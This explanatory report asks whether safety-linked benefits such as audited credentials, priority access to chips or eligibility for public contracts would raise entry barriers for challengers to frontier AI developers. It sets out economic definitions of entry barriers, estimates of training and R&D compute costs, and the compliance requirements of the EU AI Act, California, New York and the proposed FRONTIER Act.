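# Do safety-linked benefits raise entry barriers for new frontier AI developers when compute already costs billions?

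## What are safety-linked benefits, and when is something a barrier to entry?

A safety-linked benefit is an advantage that a government, a supplier or an industry body gives only to AI developers with a safety credential. A safety credential is outside evidence, such as an audit, a licence or membership of a safety coalition, that a developer meets a safety standard. The advantage might be the right to bid for public contracts, priority in the queue for new chips, or official recognition. Such benefits would give companies a commercial reason to take safety seriously, but they might also protect leading companies from new competitors.

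Suppose a young company has raised $4 billion and plans to spend nearly all of it on the computing it needs to train a leading model. The government announces that only developers certified by an approved safety auditor may bid for a group of large contracts, and a chip maker says that certified developers will get its newest processors first. The audit costs $10 million. (All these figures are invented.) On one view, the audit is not a barrier to entry, because it costs a quarter of one percent of the company's money and anyone who can buy $4 billion of computing can buy an audit. On the other view, the barrier depends on what the company loses if it fails to get the certificate or gets it a year late. The contracts go to its rivals, it trains on older chips, and the investors it needs for the next round may decide not to invest.

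### Who would need a credential, and for what

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) count as frontier developers only organisations that design and train complete systems at the leading edge. They find that a handful of private companies qualify, and they exclude the many businesses that build products on someone else's model. Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that international rules could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are incumbents because they have revenue, chips and customers. A company trying to join them is a challenger, even if it has raised billions.

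A safety case shows what a credential might involve. The nuclear and aviation industries already use them. The developer writes a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough in a particular setting and supports it with test results. An independent reviewer checks the argument, and somebody with authority then decides whether to deploy, buy or license the system. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case for an AI model, the developer has to argue that the yearly chance of the model causing an event with a thousand or more deaths is below one in ten million. The evidence includes a report by outside testers who have tried to make the model misbehave. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are at an early stage and that best practice is not yet settled.

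What a future credential would require is still undecided, and the incumbents are among those trying to decide it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies have in mind something like the American body that oversees brokers and investment firms. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* adds that they plan to run it without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. If such a body came to certify developers, challengers seeking certification would have to meet standards written by their competitors.

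A developer that does nothing to meet a legal duty breaks the law, while one that does nothing to earn a benefit stays within the law but goes without the advantage. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the duties that California, New York and Illinois have imposed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposes a heavier duty in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wants compulsory third-party testing of every model above a certain amount of training compute, and a government power to block the release of models that present unacceptable risks. The essay also includes a benefit reserved for members of a coalition of democracies, which would share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries, but those members would be states, not companies.

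Other recent US measures fall somewhere in between. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, asks developers to voluntarily let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order stops short of formal licensing. Trusted partners get early access to the most advanced models, which others cannot get, but they are users of AI, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that there are no public criteria for becoming one. If a similar arrangement applied to developers, a challenger would have more to fear from it than from an expensive audit, because it would not know what to spend money on to qualify. Robles's *GSA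 memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (2026) reports special contract terms for federal purchases of AI from 19 October 2026. Conditions on selling AI to the US government therefore already exist, although a contract term is not in itself a safety credential.

A safety-linked benefit becomes more like a duty as it becomes more valuable. Belfield, for instance, would let companies accumulate the largest concentrations of advanced chips only if they submit to oversight. Nobody can train a frontier model without those chips, so this benefit is in substance a licence to develop frontier models.

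### What economists mean by a barrier

Economists have argued about the meaning of "barrier to entry" since the 1950s, and the two most common definitions classify much of the AI industry differently. Joe Bain (1956) defined a barrier as an advantage that lets established firms keep prices above the competitive level, and so earn more than normal profits, without drawing in new firms. George Stigler (1968) defined it as a cost that a firm must bear to enter an industry and that the firms already there do not bear. McAfee and Mialon (2004), in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, trace the confusion this caused in American courts. In 1984, a federal appeals court held in a case against AT&T that the need for a large capital outlay was an important barrier. Two years later, another court applied Stigler's definition and found no barriers in the insurance industry.

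The common claim that the price of computing keeps newcomers out of AI relies on Bain's definition of a barrier to entry. Under Stigler's definition, a $4 billion computing bill is not a barrier if incumbents also had to pay such bills and newcomers can buy chips on the same terms.

The two definitions again lead to different conclusions about the $10 million audit. If every developer pays for it, it is not a barrier on Stigler's definition, whatever contracts depend on the certificate. Carlton (2004), in *Why Barriers to Entry are Barriers to Understanding*, describes a government that allows only 100 firms into an industry and sells the 100 licences on an open market. Every firm can buy one at the going price and earns a normal return, so on Stigler's definition there is no barrier, even though the state has capped the number of firms. Carlton thinks that refusing to call this a barrier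 seems to "mangle the English language". The law article *Entry Barriers and Contemporary Antitrust Litigation* explains that on Bain's definition it doesn't matter whether the incumbents once paid the same cost. If the audit rule deters challengers while incumbents go on earning unusually high profits, it is a barrier, even if OpenAI and the newcomer pay the auditor the same amount.

Stigler's answer can depend on a rule's details. A regulator might certify existing developers without an audit, or demand a record of several years' safe operation, which a new company cannot have. In either case, the challenger bears a cost that the incumbents did not. Rules with the same terms for everyone can also burden some companies more than others. A US government note for the OECD's *Roundtable on Barriers to Entry* (2005) gives the example of state proposals to let only lawyers supervise house sales.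 Lawyers had to pay for their licences too, but the rule would have shut out cheaper providers who had no other use for a law degree. A safety standard could similarly disadvantage developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If the standard required developers to control who uses their models, a company that sells access over the internet could comply fairly easily, but an open-weight developer would have to stop letting anyone download its models.

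McAfee and Mialon try to get past the dispute with a classification they devised with Michael Williams. They call a barrier in Stigler's sense an "economic" barrier and add an "antitrust" barrier, a cost that delays entry and leaves society worse off than if the same entry, at the same cost, had happened immediately. Suppose the audit takes a year and the government awards its contracts in the meantime. If the incumbents went through the same audit, it is an antitrust barrier but not an economic one. The antitrust test seems more useful for AI policy. Carlton similarly argues that courts and regulators should focus less on whether a barrier exists and more on how the industry will behave over the next several years. American merger guidelines generally treated entry as timely only if it would come within two years, which is a long time in an industry that replaces its leading models within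 months.

McAfee, Mialon and Williams also distinguish primary from ancillary barriers, which bears directly on the dispute about credentials. A primary barrier keeps firms out or delays them by itself, while an ancillary barrier only strengthens an existing barrier. Their *Technical Appendix to "What Is a Barrier to Entry?"* presents a small model of an ancillary barrier, in which one newcomer decides whether to compete with a single established firm. Economies of scale (lower unit costs for large producers) do not delay the newcomer by themselves. Customers' loyalty to the established brand does, and the delay is longer when there are also economies of scale.

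Two ancillary barriers can together form a primary one. McAfee and Mialon's example is sunk costs, which a firm cannot recover if it fails, combined with uncertainty about the market. Most firms can raise a large sum for a venture that will clearly be profitable, and most can tolerate some uncertainty if they can get their money back. When they can't recover the money and the prospects are unclear, it makes sense to wait until they know more, which delays entry.

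A frontier challenger is in that position because it must sink billions without knowing whether it will find customers. Its investors have another reason to hold back if a certificate might not arrive in time. A rich newcomer's ability to afford an audit is a good reason to think the audit is not a primary barrier, but it could still be an ancillary one.

### The two positions

Belfield makes the clearest case that credentials are too cheap to matter. He expects the cost of complying with frontier regulation to be "a small fraction of the overall cost of development", because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and they do so once or twice a year. He also thinks organisations with more resources will tend to be better able to cope with scrutiny. If anything, he is more pessimistic about challengers than critics of regulation are. In 2024 he expected rising computing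 costs to put frontier training beyond the reach of any start-up, in which case a credential would not exclude anyone who could otherwise have entered.

The best-known opposition comes from investors in start-ups. Guido Appenzeller and Matt Perault, writing for the venture capital firm a16z, argue in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (2025) that compliance pulls money and people away from building products, that large platforms absorb this far more easily, and that the market will end up more concentrated. The firm has an obvious interest in light rules for young companies. They also respond to the point about rich newcomers, arguing that a developer may raise billions that are already committed to training and still have a small staff and little revenue.

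A harsher form of the charge appears in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), which asks whether safety law may be a convenient way to control the market, given that the big American companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models eat into their commercial lead. Such a motive would be a reason to read the rules closely, but it would not show how much they hold challengers back.

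Belfield's remark about cost and the a16z argument both concern mandatory rules, so they don't settle what happens when a rule is optional and the reward for following it is large. Belfield's own plan suggests that these are separate questions. He offers access to chips as the incentive to accept oversight, which only works if losing the chips would hurt a developer much more than complying does.

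### Cost, revenue and inputs

A credential can raise a challenger's costs, lower its expected revenue, or cut it off from something it needs. Belfield and a16z are mostly arguing about cost. In the invented case, the audit raises the cost of entry from $4 billion to $4.01 billion, which would deter only a company that was already close to giving up. The US note to the OECD explains that American competition agencies weigh the unrecoverable cost of entry against the likely returns and do not treat a high cost as decisive in itself. Even a small cost can deter a firm if the returns are also small.

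Losing revenue can reduce the company's expected surplus much more than the cost of an audit. Say the company expects to earn back $5 billion on its $4 billion, and $600 million of that would come from the restricted contracts. The audit would reduce its $1 billion surplus by $10 million, while losing the contracts would reduce it by $600 million. The agencies have seen established firms keep revenue from newcomers in a similar way, by offering special prices to the particular customers a newcomer needed to reach a workable size.

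If the audit is cheap and open to everyone, the challenger will buy it and keep the contracts. Its revenue is at risk only when it cannot quickly buy the credential, because the queue is long, the criteria are vague or the standard requires a track record. A well-run scheme might even help newcomers. The agencies found that customers who would suffer badly from a faulty product often refuse to buy from a firm without an established record, and a respected certificate could substitute for that record.

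Chips are the clearest case of an input that a rule could withhold. The agencies have found a few markets where newcomers stayed out because they could not obtain an essential supply, usually a scarce natural resource but sometimes a key manufactured part. A challenger with $4 billion cannot train its model if it cannot buy suitable chips, so comparing the audit fee with the computing budget is irrelevant in that case. Short of a total refusal, a developer that has to wait six months or use the previous generation of processors faces higher costs and a later start. How much that hurts depends on how scarce the newest chips are and whether anyone enforces the condition.

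## How much does it cost to reach the AI frontier?

The invented company had $4 billion for computing, which made a $10 million audit look trivial. Whether a real challenger needs that much depends on what the money has to cover. A "billion-dollar training run" usually means the final run that produces the released model. Most final runs have cost well under a billion dollars, according to the best public estimates. Developers spend far more on earlier experiments, and they need additional computing to serve customers after release.

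### The price of one run

Developers rarely publish the cost of a training run, but outsiders can estimate it from the number of operations. Denain and Wu (2026) do this with a short formula in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI companies' computing power and finances.

*Cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour*

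Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can theoretically perform per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed a developer achieves in practice. The factor of 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $160 million on Nvidia's H800 chips at $2 per chip-hour. The H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and connections, can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 35% utilisation, it completes roughly 1.25 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. The run therefore needs about 80 million chip-hours, or about 37,000 chips working for three months.

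These assumptions are on the efficient side. Denain and Wu give ranges of 15% to 35% for utilisation in most training and $1.50 to $3.00 for rental prices. Across those ranges, the same run costs between about $120 million and $560 million. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well, raises the cost further because the chips are busy for much less of the time. Denain and Wu estimate its utilisation at 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. If half of the 10²⁶ operations were reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the $160 million run would cost about $360 million.

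Newer chips perform more operations per hour but cost more to rent, so using them changes both the speed and the price in the formula. Storing numbers in a less precise format on the same H800 raises Denain and Wu's peak speed by about half and lowers the cost of the run to about $105 million. The $160 million is therefore a rough guide to the cost, and a developer buying computing in late 2026 would pay a different amount.

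In December 2026, Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The statement accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by the company's chief science officer. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, points out that the count includes reinforcement learning and other late stages of training.

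On the H800 assumptions, the final training run for a model that helped advance the frontier in 2026 could have cost $160 million or less. Anthropic uses other chips and pays its own prices, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The word "most" also allows exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov argues that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more compute. If one of them, Fable 5.0, needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations, as he supposes, its run would cost about $480 million by the same formula. The operation count is his guess, and Anthropic has not published one.

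A challenger might also need more operations than Anthropic to train an equally good model. McCandlish says that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, and that much of the recent gain in capability has come from better algorithms. A newcomer without those algorithms would have to use more compute or find the improvements itself.

At the low figure of $160 million for a run, a $10 million audit would add about 6%, which makes it look less trivial in the argument about credentials. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed that rules for large developers apply from 10²⁵ operations, IT之家 reports. A run of that size costs about $16 million on the same assumptions, so the audit would add more than half to the bill, though it would be a smaller share of a large developer's total costs.

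### Experiments and unreleased models

Before a final training run, a developer tests ideas at several scales, generates synthetic training data and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu wanted to know how large this preparatory work is compared with the final runs. Epoch AI had already estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. In January 2026, two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange and had to disclose their spending.

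For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took total R&D compute from the listing documents and the operation count for each released model from Epoch's database, estimating a range where the developer had published too little. They converted operations into dollars with the formula above. Because a company pays for research some months before the model appears, they compared each year's spending with the models released over a year that began one quarter later. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, price and any uncertain operation counts to see how much the result could vary.

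| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Final runs in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The last column is the product of the two before it. It covers all the models each company released in the matching period, so OpenAI's $480 million paid for several final runs, including the one for GPT-4.5.

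The shares are imprecise. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost an estimated $5 million to $51 million (90% interval). Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. Denain and Wu regard 12.2% as a lower bound because they removed Hailuo's final runs but could not remove the research behind them. Z.ai's R&D figure includes computing bought from outside suppliers but not hardware the company owned, so its true share is probably below 12.3%.

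In a separate breakdown, Epoch AI puts MiniMax's R&D compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025 alone, almost exactly what Denain and Wu give for twelve months. If MiniMax also spent a meaningful sum in the last quarter of 2024, its twelve-month total was higher than Denain and Wu's figure, and the share spent on final training runs was lower than 22.6%.

None of these corrections would make the final run the main expense. Still, three companies are too few to establish a general ratio, and the OpenAI figure is for 2024. The shares also measure spending rather than computing operations. Research accounts for a smaller share of operations because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, since jobs fail and researchers stop to debug them.

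With that caution, the shares give a rough estimate of the total R&D compute spending behind a $160 million run. A developer that spent this much on final runs in a year, and divided its budget as OpenAI did in 2024, would spend about $1.7 billion on R&D compute. The total would be about $1.3 billion with Z.ai's division and about $700 million with MiniMax's. A billion dollars is a reasonable figure for the research programme, though it can be several times too high for the final run alone.

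It is possible that a challenger could skip much of the research. A company behind the frontier can read published papers, study how the leading models behave, or train on their outputs, and what it saves on experiments it can put into final runs. Denain and Wu looked for this in their data and found it only in part. MiniMax does seem to put a larger share into final runs than OpenAI does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and they draw no firm conclusion. (Matching last year's models also becomes cheaper with time, which is a different thing from reaching the current frontier.)

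A single successful idea can cost very little to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates the computing used to develop the training methods found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two prominent open-weight models. FlashAttention, a widely used way to speed up a central step in language models, took about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or around $1,000 at the prices above. Other methods needed far more computing, and the amount required for the demanding ones has doubled each year. Frontier developers spend much of their money finding out which of many plausible ideas still work at large scale, and a follower avoids that cost only for ideas that have become public.

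A $10 million audit would have equalled 0.2% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024, compared with nearly 5% for Z.ai and 7% for MiniMax. Belfield's expectation that compliance would be a small fraction of development costs therefore holds easily for a company of OpenAI's size, but less clearly for a smaller developer still trying to reach the frontier.

### A quarter's spending at Anthropic

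The largest recent figures come from Anthropic, which published its accounts in preparation for selling shares to the public. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) puts this at close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. At Anthropic's rate in that quarter, $160 million pays for about a day and a half of compute and infrastructure. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year.

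The $9.9 billion includes the computing that answers customers' requests, so it is not the price of reaching the frontier. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that, of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, most went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. If the proportions were similar in the third quarter, Anthropic spent up to $3.3 billion on serving customers and about $5 billion or more on R&D. The proportions may well have changed, since revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third.

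Part of the cost also comes from getting computing quickly. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of the quarter's computing under short-term commitments, which it says cost significantly more than comparable multi-year contracts. It plans to replace this capacity with cheaper long-term supply as data centres dedicated to it open.

A challenger with few customers could spend less than $9.9 billion a quarter, but it would need enough R&D compute to find the improvements its rivals are finding. Anthropic's spending is a better guide to that amount. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025. The company exceeded that in the first six months of 2026, even if only just over half of the $8.9 billion it spent in that period went to research. The hypothetical challenger's $4 billion would have paid for about a year of R&D compute at Anthropic's 2025 rate,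 or less than six months at its 2026 rate.

### The 2024 forecast of billion-dollar runs

Much of the discussion of billion-dollar training runs goes back to *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). The paper covers 41 models that were each among the ten most compute-intensive when released. It estimates the cost of each model's final training run as the value the hardware lost during the run plus the cost of electricity. This cost had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the most expensive at $40 million. If the trend continued from there, the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Amodei had predicted faster growth, with developers spending close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024.

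Amodei's prediction looks too early, at least for OpenAI, which spent about half a billion dollars on all its final training runs that year. The forecast by Cottier and colleagues is harder to judge because developers keep the size of their largest runs secret. Anthropic's disclosure shows that a developer could release leading models in 2026 for far less than $1 billion each. But the forecast was about the single most expensive model, and it may be only slightly early. Nesov guesses that a large Anthropic run due to begin in January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. That would cost $2.4 billion under the H800 assumptions, though it should cost less on newer chips.

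Cottier and colleagues also concluded that only the best-funded organisations would be able to finance frontier models. That conclusion has held up better than the forecast for individual runs, partly because they underestimated the computing needed beyond the final run. They assumed that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times the computing of its final run, whereas Denain and Wu's shares imply total R&D spending of four to ten times the cost of final runs. The ranges aren't quite comparable, because Denain and Wu include basic research and unreleased models, but a challenger has to pay for those too.

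### What a challenger has to fund

Epoch AI has broken down the expenses of three developers. Anthropic's figures come from press reports of the company's own projections for 2025, and the other two developers' figures come from stock exchange documents.

| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
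| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (including other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | included above | 86 | 48 |

R&D compute was each company's largest expense, at 42% to 59% of the total. All three had more revenue than they spent on computing to serve customers. Their losses came from research, staff and other costs, which a challenger has to ask investors to cover. MiniMax spent about six dollars for each dollar of revenue, and Z.ai spent more than eleven.

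A new developer still has to pay for the computing to serve customers before it knows how many it will have, and prices may fall in the meantime. Anthropic estimated that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A challenger that arrives six months late may have to charge less than it planned.

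Staff have become a smaller part of the total cost. Cottier and colleagues found that researchers and engineers, including their equity, accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing four earlier models, among them GPT-3 and GPT-4. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on personnel, including $1.1 billion in stock-based pay. Its personnel spending was about a sixth of its compute spending. A challenger can also save cash by paying partly in shares, but only if the people it wants to hire believe the shares will be worth something.

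A developer must pay all of these costs again for the next generation of models. Suppose a challenger spends $1 billion on R&D compute in its first year, and the amount it needs grows by a factor of 2.4 each year, the rate that Cottier and colleagues found for final training runs. It would need $2.4 billion in the second year and nearly $5.8 billion in the third, for a three-year total of over $9 billion. Even a successful first model might not bring in enough to pay for the second. The challenger would then have to return to investors, so any condition that matters to them, including a safety credential, can affect it more than once.

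Renting computing power spares a challenger the even larger cost of building its own. Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million to buy, twenty times their $40 million estimate for the final training run. A one-gigawatt data centre now costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. There is capacity to rent, since Epoch AI also estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Their share may rise considerably within a few years.

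Incumbents can secure long-term capacity on a scale few newcomers could match. Nolan reports that by the autumn of 2026 Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. It could make such commitments before it had the revenue to cover them. When it announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, and Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the project. Suppliers have also taken on some of the risk. The chip designer Broadcom agreed to absorb losses on a $63 billion lease if Anthropic defaults.

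A challenger without that kind of backing may have to rent computing for short periods at the higher price. Anthropic also pays that price for part of its computing, but expects to move to cheaper contracts. If newcomers cannot get the same contracts, they face a cost that incumbents can avoid, which comes close to an entry barrier even under Stigler's narrow definition.

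## How much does a safety credential cost, and who must pay for it?

The $10 million audit in the invented example is expensive compared with one early estimate. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates that complying with a strict draft of Europe's AI law would cost about €1.4 million for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, less than a thousandth of the developer's investment in the model. That figure covers testing and paperwork. A developer will spend far more if it also guards its models against theft, employs safety researchers all year and delays a release to fix a problem. The legal requirements for these measures depend on the company's size, and several thresholds exempt young developers from the heavier duties.

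### What the 2023 estimate counted

In December 2023, The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, published figures for the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act. European institutions were still negotiating the Act, and The Future Society, which was arguing for stricter rules on general-purpose models, considered Article 28b the most demanding text under discussion. The article would have required developers to test their models with independent experts, write technical documentation and run a quality management system. The adopted Act differs from the draft, so the figures are out of date, but they show what compliance costs consist of. They include only the cost of work that Article 28b would have added to what leading developers already did.

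| Cost per model | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | about €483,000 | €644,042 |
| External evaluation | €101,162 | €137,948 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total compliance cost | €823,662 | about €981,000 | about €1.4 million |
| Investment in the model | €61 million | €234 million | €1,993 million |
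| Compliance as a share of investment | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

For the smallest model, internal evaluation takes five people three months. Three are operations or legal staff paid €200,000 a year, and two are researchers paid €424,906 a year, the highest salary The Future Society found in Anthropic's advertisements for such jobs. Each tenfold increase in training compute lengthens the work by a third.

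An external evaluation costs about €92,000. This covers an outside expert at $3,000 a day for ten days (about €27,600), the time the developer's staff spend helping (about €34,400), and a flat €30,000 fee from the evaluator for everything else. The Future Society assumes that one model in ten fails and needs a second evaluation, which raises the expected cost to about €101,000. At 10²⁶ operations, the evaluation takes three months instead of one and costs about €216,000. There, it assumes that nine models in ten fail the first time, which raises the expected cost to €410,201. The estimates for documentation and quality management are the same at every size and are based on the European Commission's 2021 figures.

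The percentages are less reliable than the euro amounts, because The Future Society compares the cost of compliance with the price of buying the chips. It argued that developers had to buy their own because cloud companies often lacked clusters large enough for the biggest runs. A challenger that rents its chips invests much less in each model. Compliance, at roughly $1.5 million, would be about 1% of the $160 million price of a rented run of 10²⁶ operations. For a run of 10²⁵ operations, it would add nearly 7% to the price. Both shares shrink once the budget includes experiments and staff.

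A bigger weakness is that The Future Society allows only 30 expert-days of outside testing for each evaluation, even for the most advanced model. In that time, an evaluator could check documents and repeat some tests, but could hardly support a safety case like the one Buhl and colleagues sketch. A credential that required such evidence would cost far more than €1.4 million.

### Costs beyond testing and paperwork

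The Future Society's estimate covers five evaluators for a few months, but a developer that wants to keep finding problems needs permanent safety staff. A team of 50 researchers at the same €424,906 salary would cost about €21 million a year, or 15 times the entire compliance bill for a 10²⁶ model. The developer also has to protect the model's weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy and run. The estimate omits this cost, although Article 28b mentions cybersecurity. Staff and security costs do not fall much when a company has fewer customers, so they take a larger share of a challenger's budget.

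A filter that checks each request to the finished product for dangerous content uses additional computing, so its cost grows with the number of requests. On Epoch AI's figures for 2025, a filter that added 5% to the cost of serving customers would have cost Anthropic $135 million over the year and MiniMax about $2 million over nine months. A newcomer with few customers would pay little for the computing, though it might lose some of those customers if the filter also blocked harmless requests.

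Delay could cost a challenger more than any of these, and the fee for a certificate is a poor guide to how long it will take. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* cites a 2014 government report which found that the average American environmental impact statement took 1,675 days. These statements cost between $250,000 and $2 million each, so a fairly cheap document could hold up a project for four and a half years. There is no reason for reviews of AI models to be that slow, but a challenger that spends $150 million a month would spend $450 million during even a three-month wait for a certificate. Some of that money could still go to research on the next model, but the finished model would earn nothing in the meantime.

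The price of an audit will also depend on who is allowed to perform one. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would have the government license the organisations that assess the largest developers. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit their testing methods for approval. Few organisations may qualify at first, and they could charge high fees or have long waiting lists. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects competition to help, because no developer wants a verifier with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive.

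Competition between auditors can weaken audits when nobody checks the auditors. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill Anthropic has circulated in Congress would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Such audits would hardly burden a new developer, but a buyer would have little reason to trust the certificate.

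A full programme could plausibly cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Say it costs $100 million over three years, spread evenly.

| Developer's budget over three years | Share taken by a $100 million programme |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% |
| $4 billion | 2.5% |
| $10 billion | 1% |
| $120 billion (Anthropic's compute and infrastructure at its late-2026 rate) | less than 0.1% |

A 10% share would be a real handicap, because the challenger would have that much less to spend on computing than a rival with no programme. Developers compete on the quality of their models, so investors would notice. A 1% share would matter much less. The burden is also heaviest early on. For the challenger in the previous section, whose R&D compute spending grows from $1 billion in its first year to nearly $5.8 billion in its third, the programme would equal 3.3% of that spending in the first year and 0.6%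 in the third. Belfield's view of compliance costs therefore holds for tests and documents at almost any frontier budget, but it holds for a full programme only if the developer has a budget of several billion dollars.

### Which developers the laws cover

Most of the rules use training compute to decide which models they cover, and some add a test of the company's size. American statutes call any company that has trained a model above their compute threshold a "frontier developer", even if better models have since been released.

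| Rule | Training compute | Company size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | over 10²⁵ operations | no test | the Act's main duties for the most capable general-purpose models |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | over 10²⁶ | no test | transparency reports, incident reports |
| The same two laws, large developers | over 10²⁶ | revenue over $500 million a year | also a published safety framework |
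| FRONTIER Act (proposed), all frontier developers | over 10²⁶ | no test | transparency reports, incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | over 10²⁶ | over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, over 36 months | also a published safety framework, registration and a yearly outside audit |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | over 10²⁶ | over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, over 36 months | also continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

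California and New York impose much the same requirements on large AI developers. New York adopted its law in December 2025, three months after California, and Botero and Zweifel-Keegan report in *The new frontier* that an amendment signed in March 2026 aligned the two laws. Gluck finds in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that both require large developers to publish a framework with identical contents, so one document should largely serve for both states. The framework explains how the company assesses catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and uses outside evaluators. The states set different deadlines for reporting incidents, with California generally allowing 15 days and New York 72 hours.

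New York also charges large developers for its oversight. They must file an ownership statement, renew it every two years and share the cost of running the programme. Gluck's summary describes the shares only as "pro rata", without giving the basis for dividing them. If the state divided the cost equally, a company just over the $500 million threshold would pay as much as the largest developer, whereas it would pay less if the shares were based on revenue.

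Neither state prescribes particular tests. A developer can comply by publishing its own methods and following them. This is cheaper than passing an audit, but it gives the developer no outside evidence that it meets a standard. A challenger that obeys both laws would still have to buy a safety credential if a customer or chip supplier asked for one.

The FRONTIER Act would create something closer to a credential. An outside auditor would check every year whether large developers follow their own frameworks. For very large developers, a licensed verifier would judge whether the framework and the company's practices reduce catastrophic risk enough. King compares the audit to checking whether a student's essay answers the question, and the verifier's work to judging whether its arguments are sound. The verifier could see the company's records at any time and would report every six months, which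 is much more work than the 30 expert-days in The Future Society's estimate.

None of these ordinary duties would make a developer wait for permission to release a model. The transparency report is due by the day of release, and the audit is annual. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Commerce Department could halt a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the department made a new finding. A safety-linked benefit is therefore more likely to cause the costly three-month wait, if a buyer or chip maker requires a certificate first.

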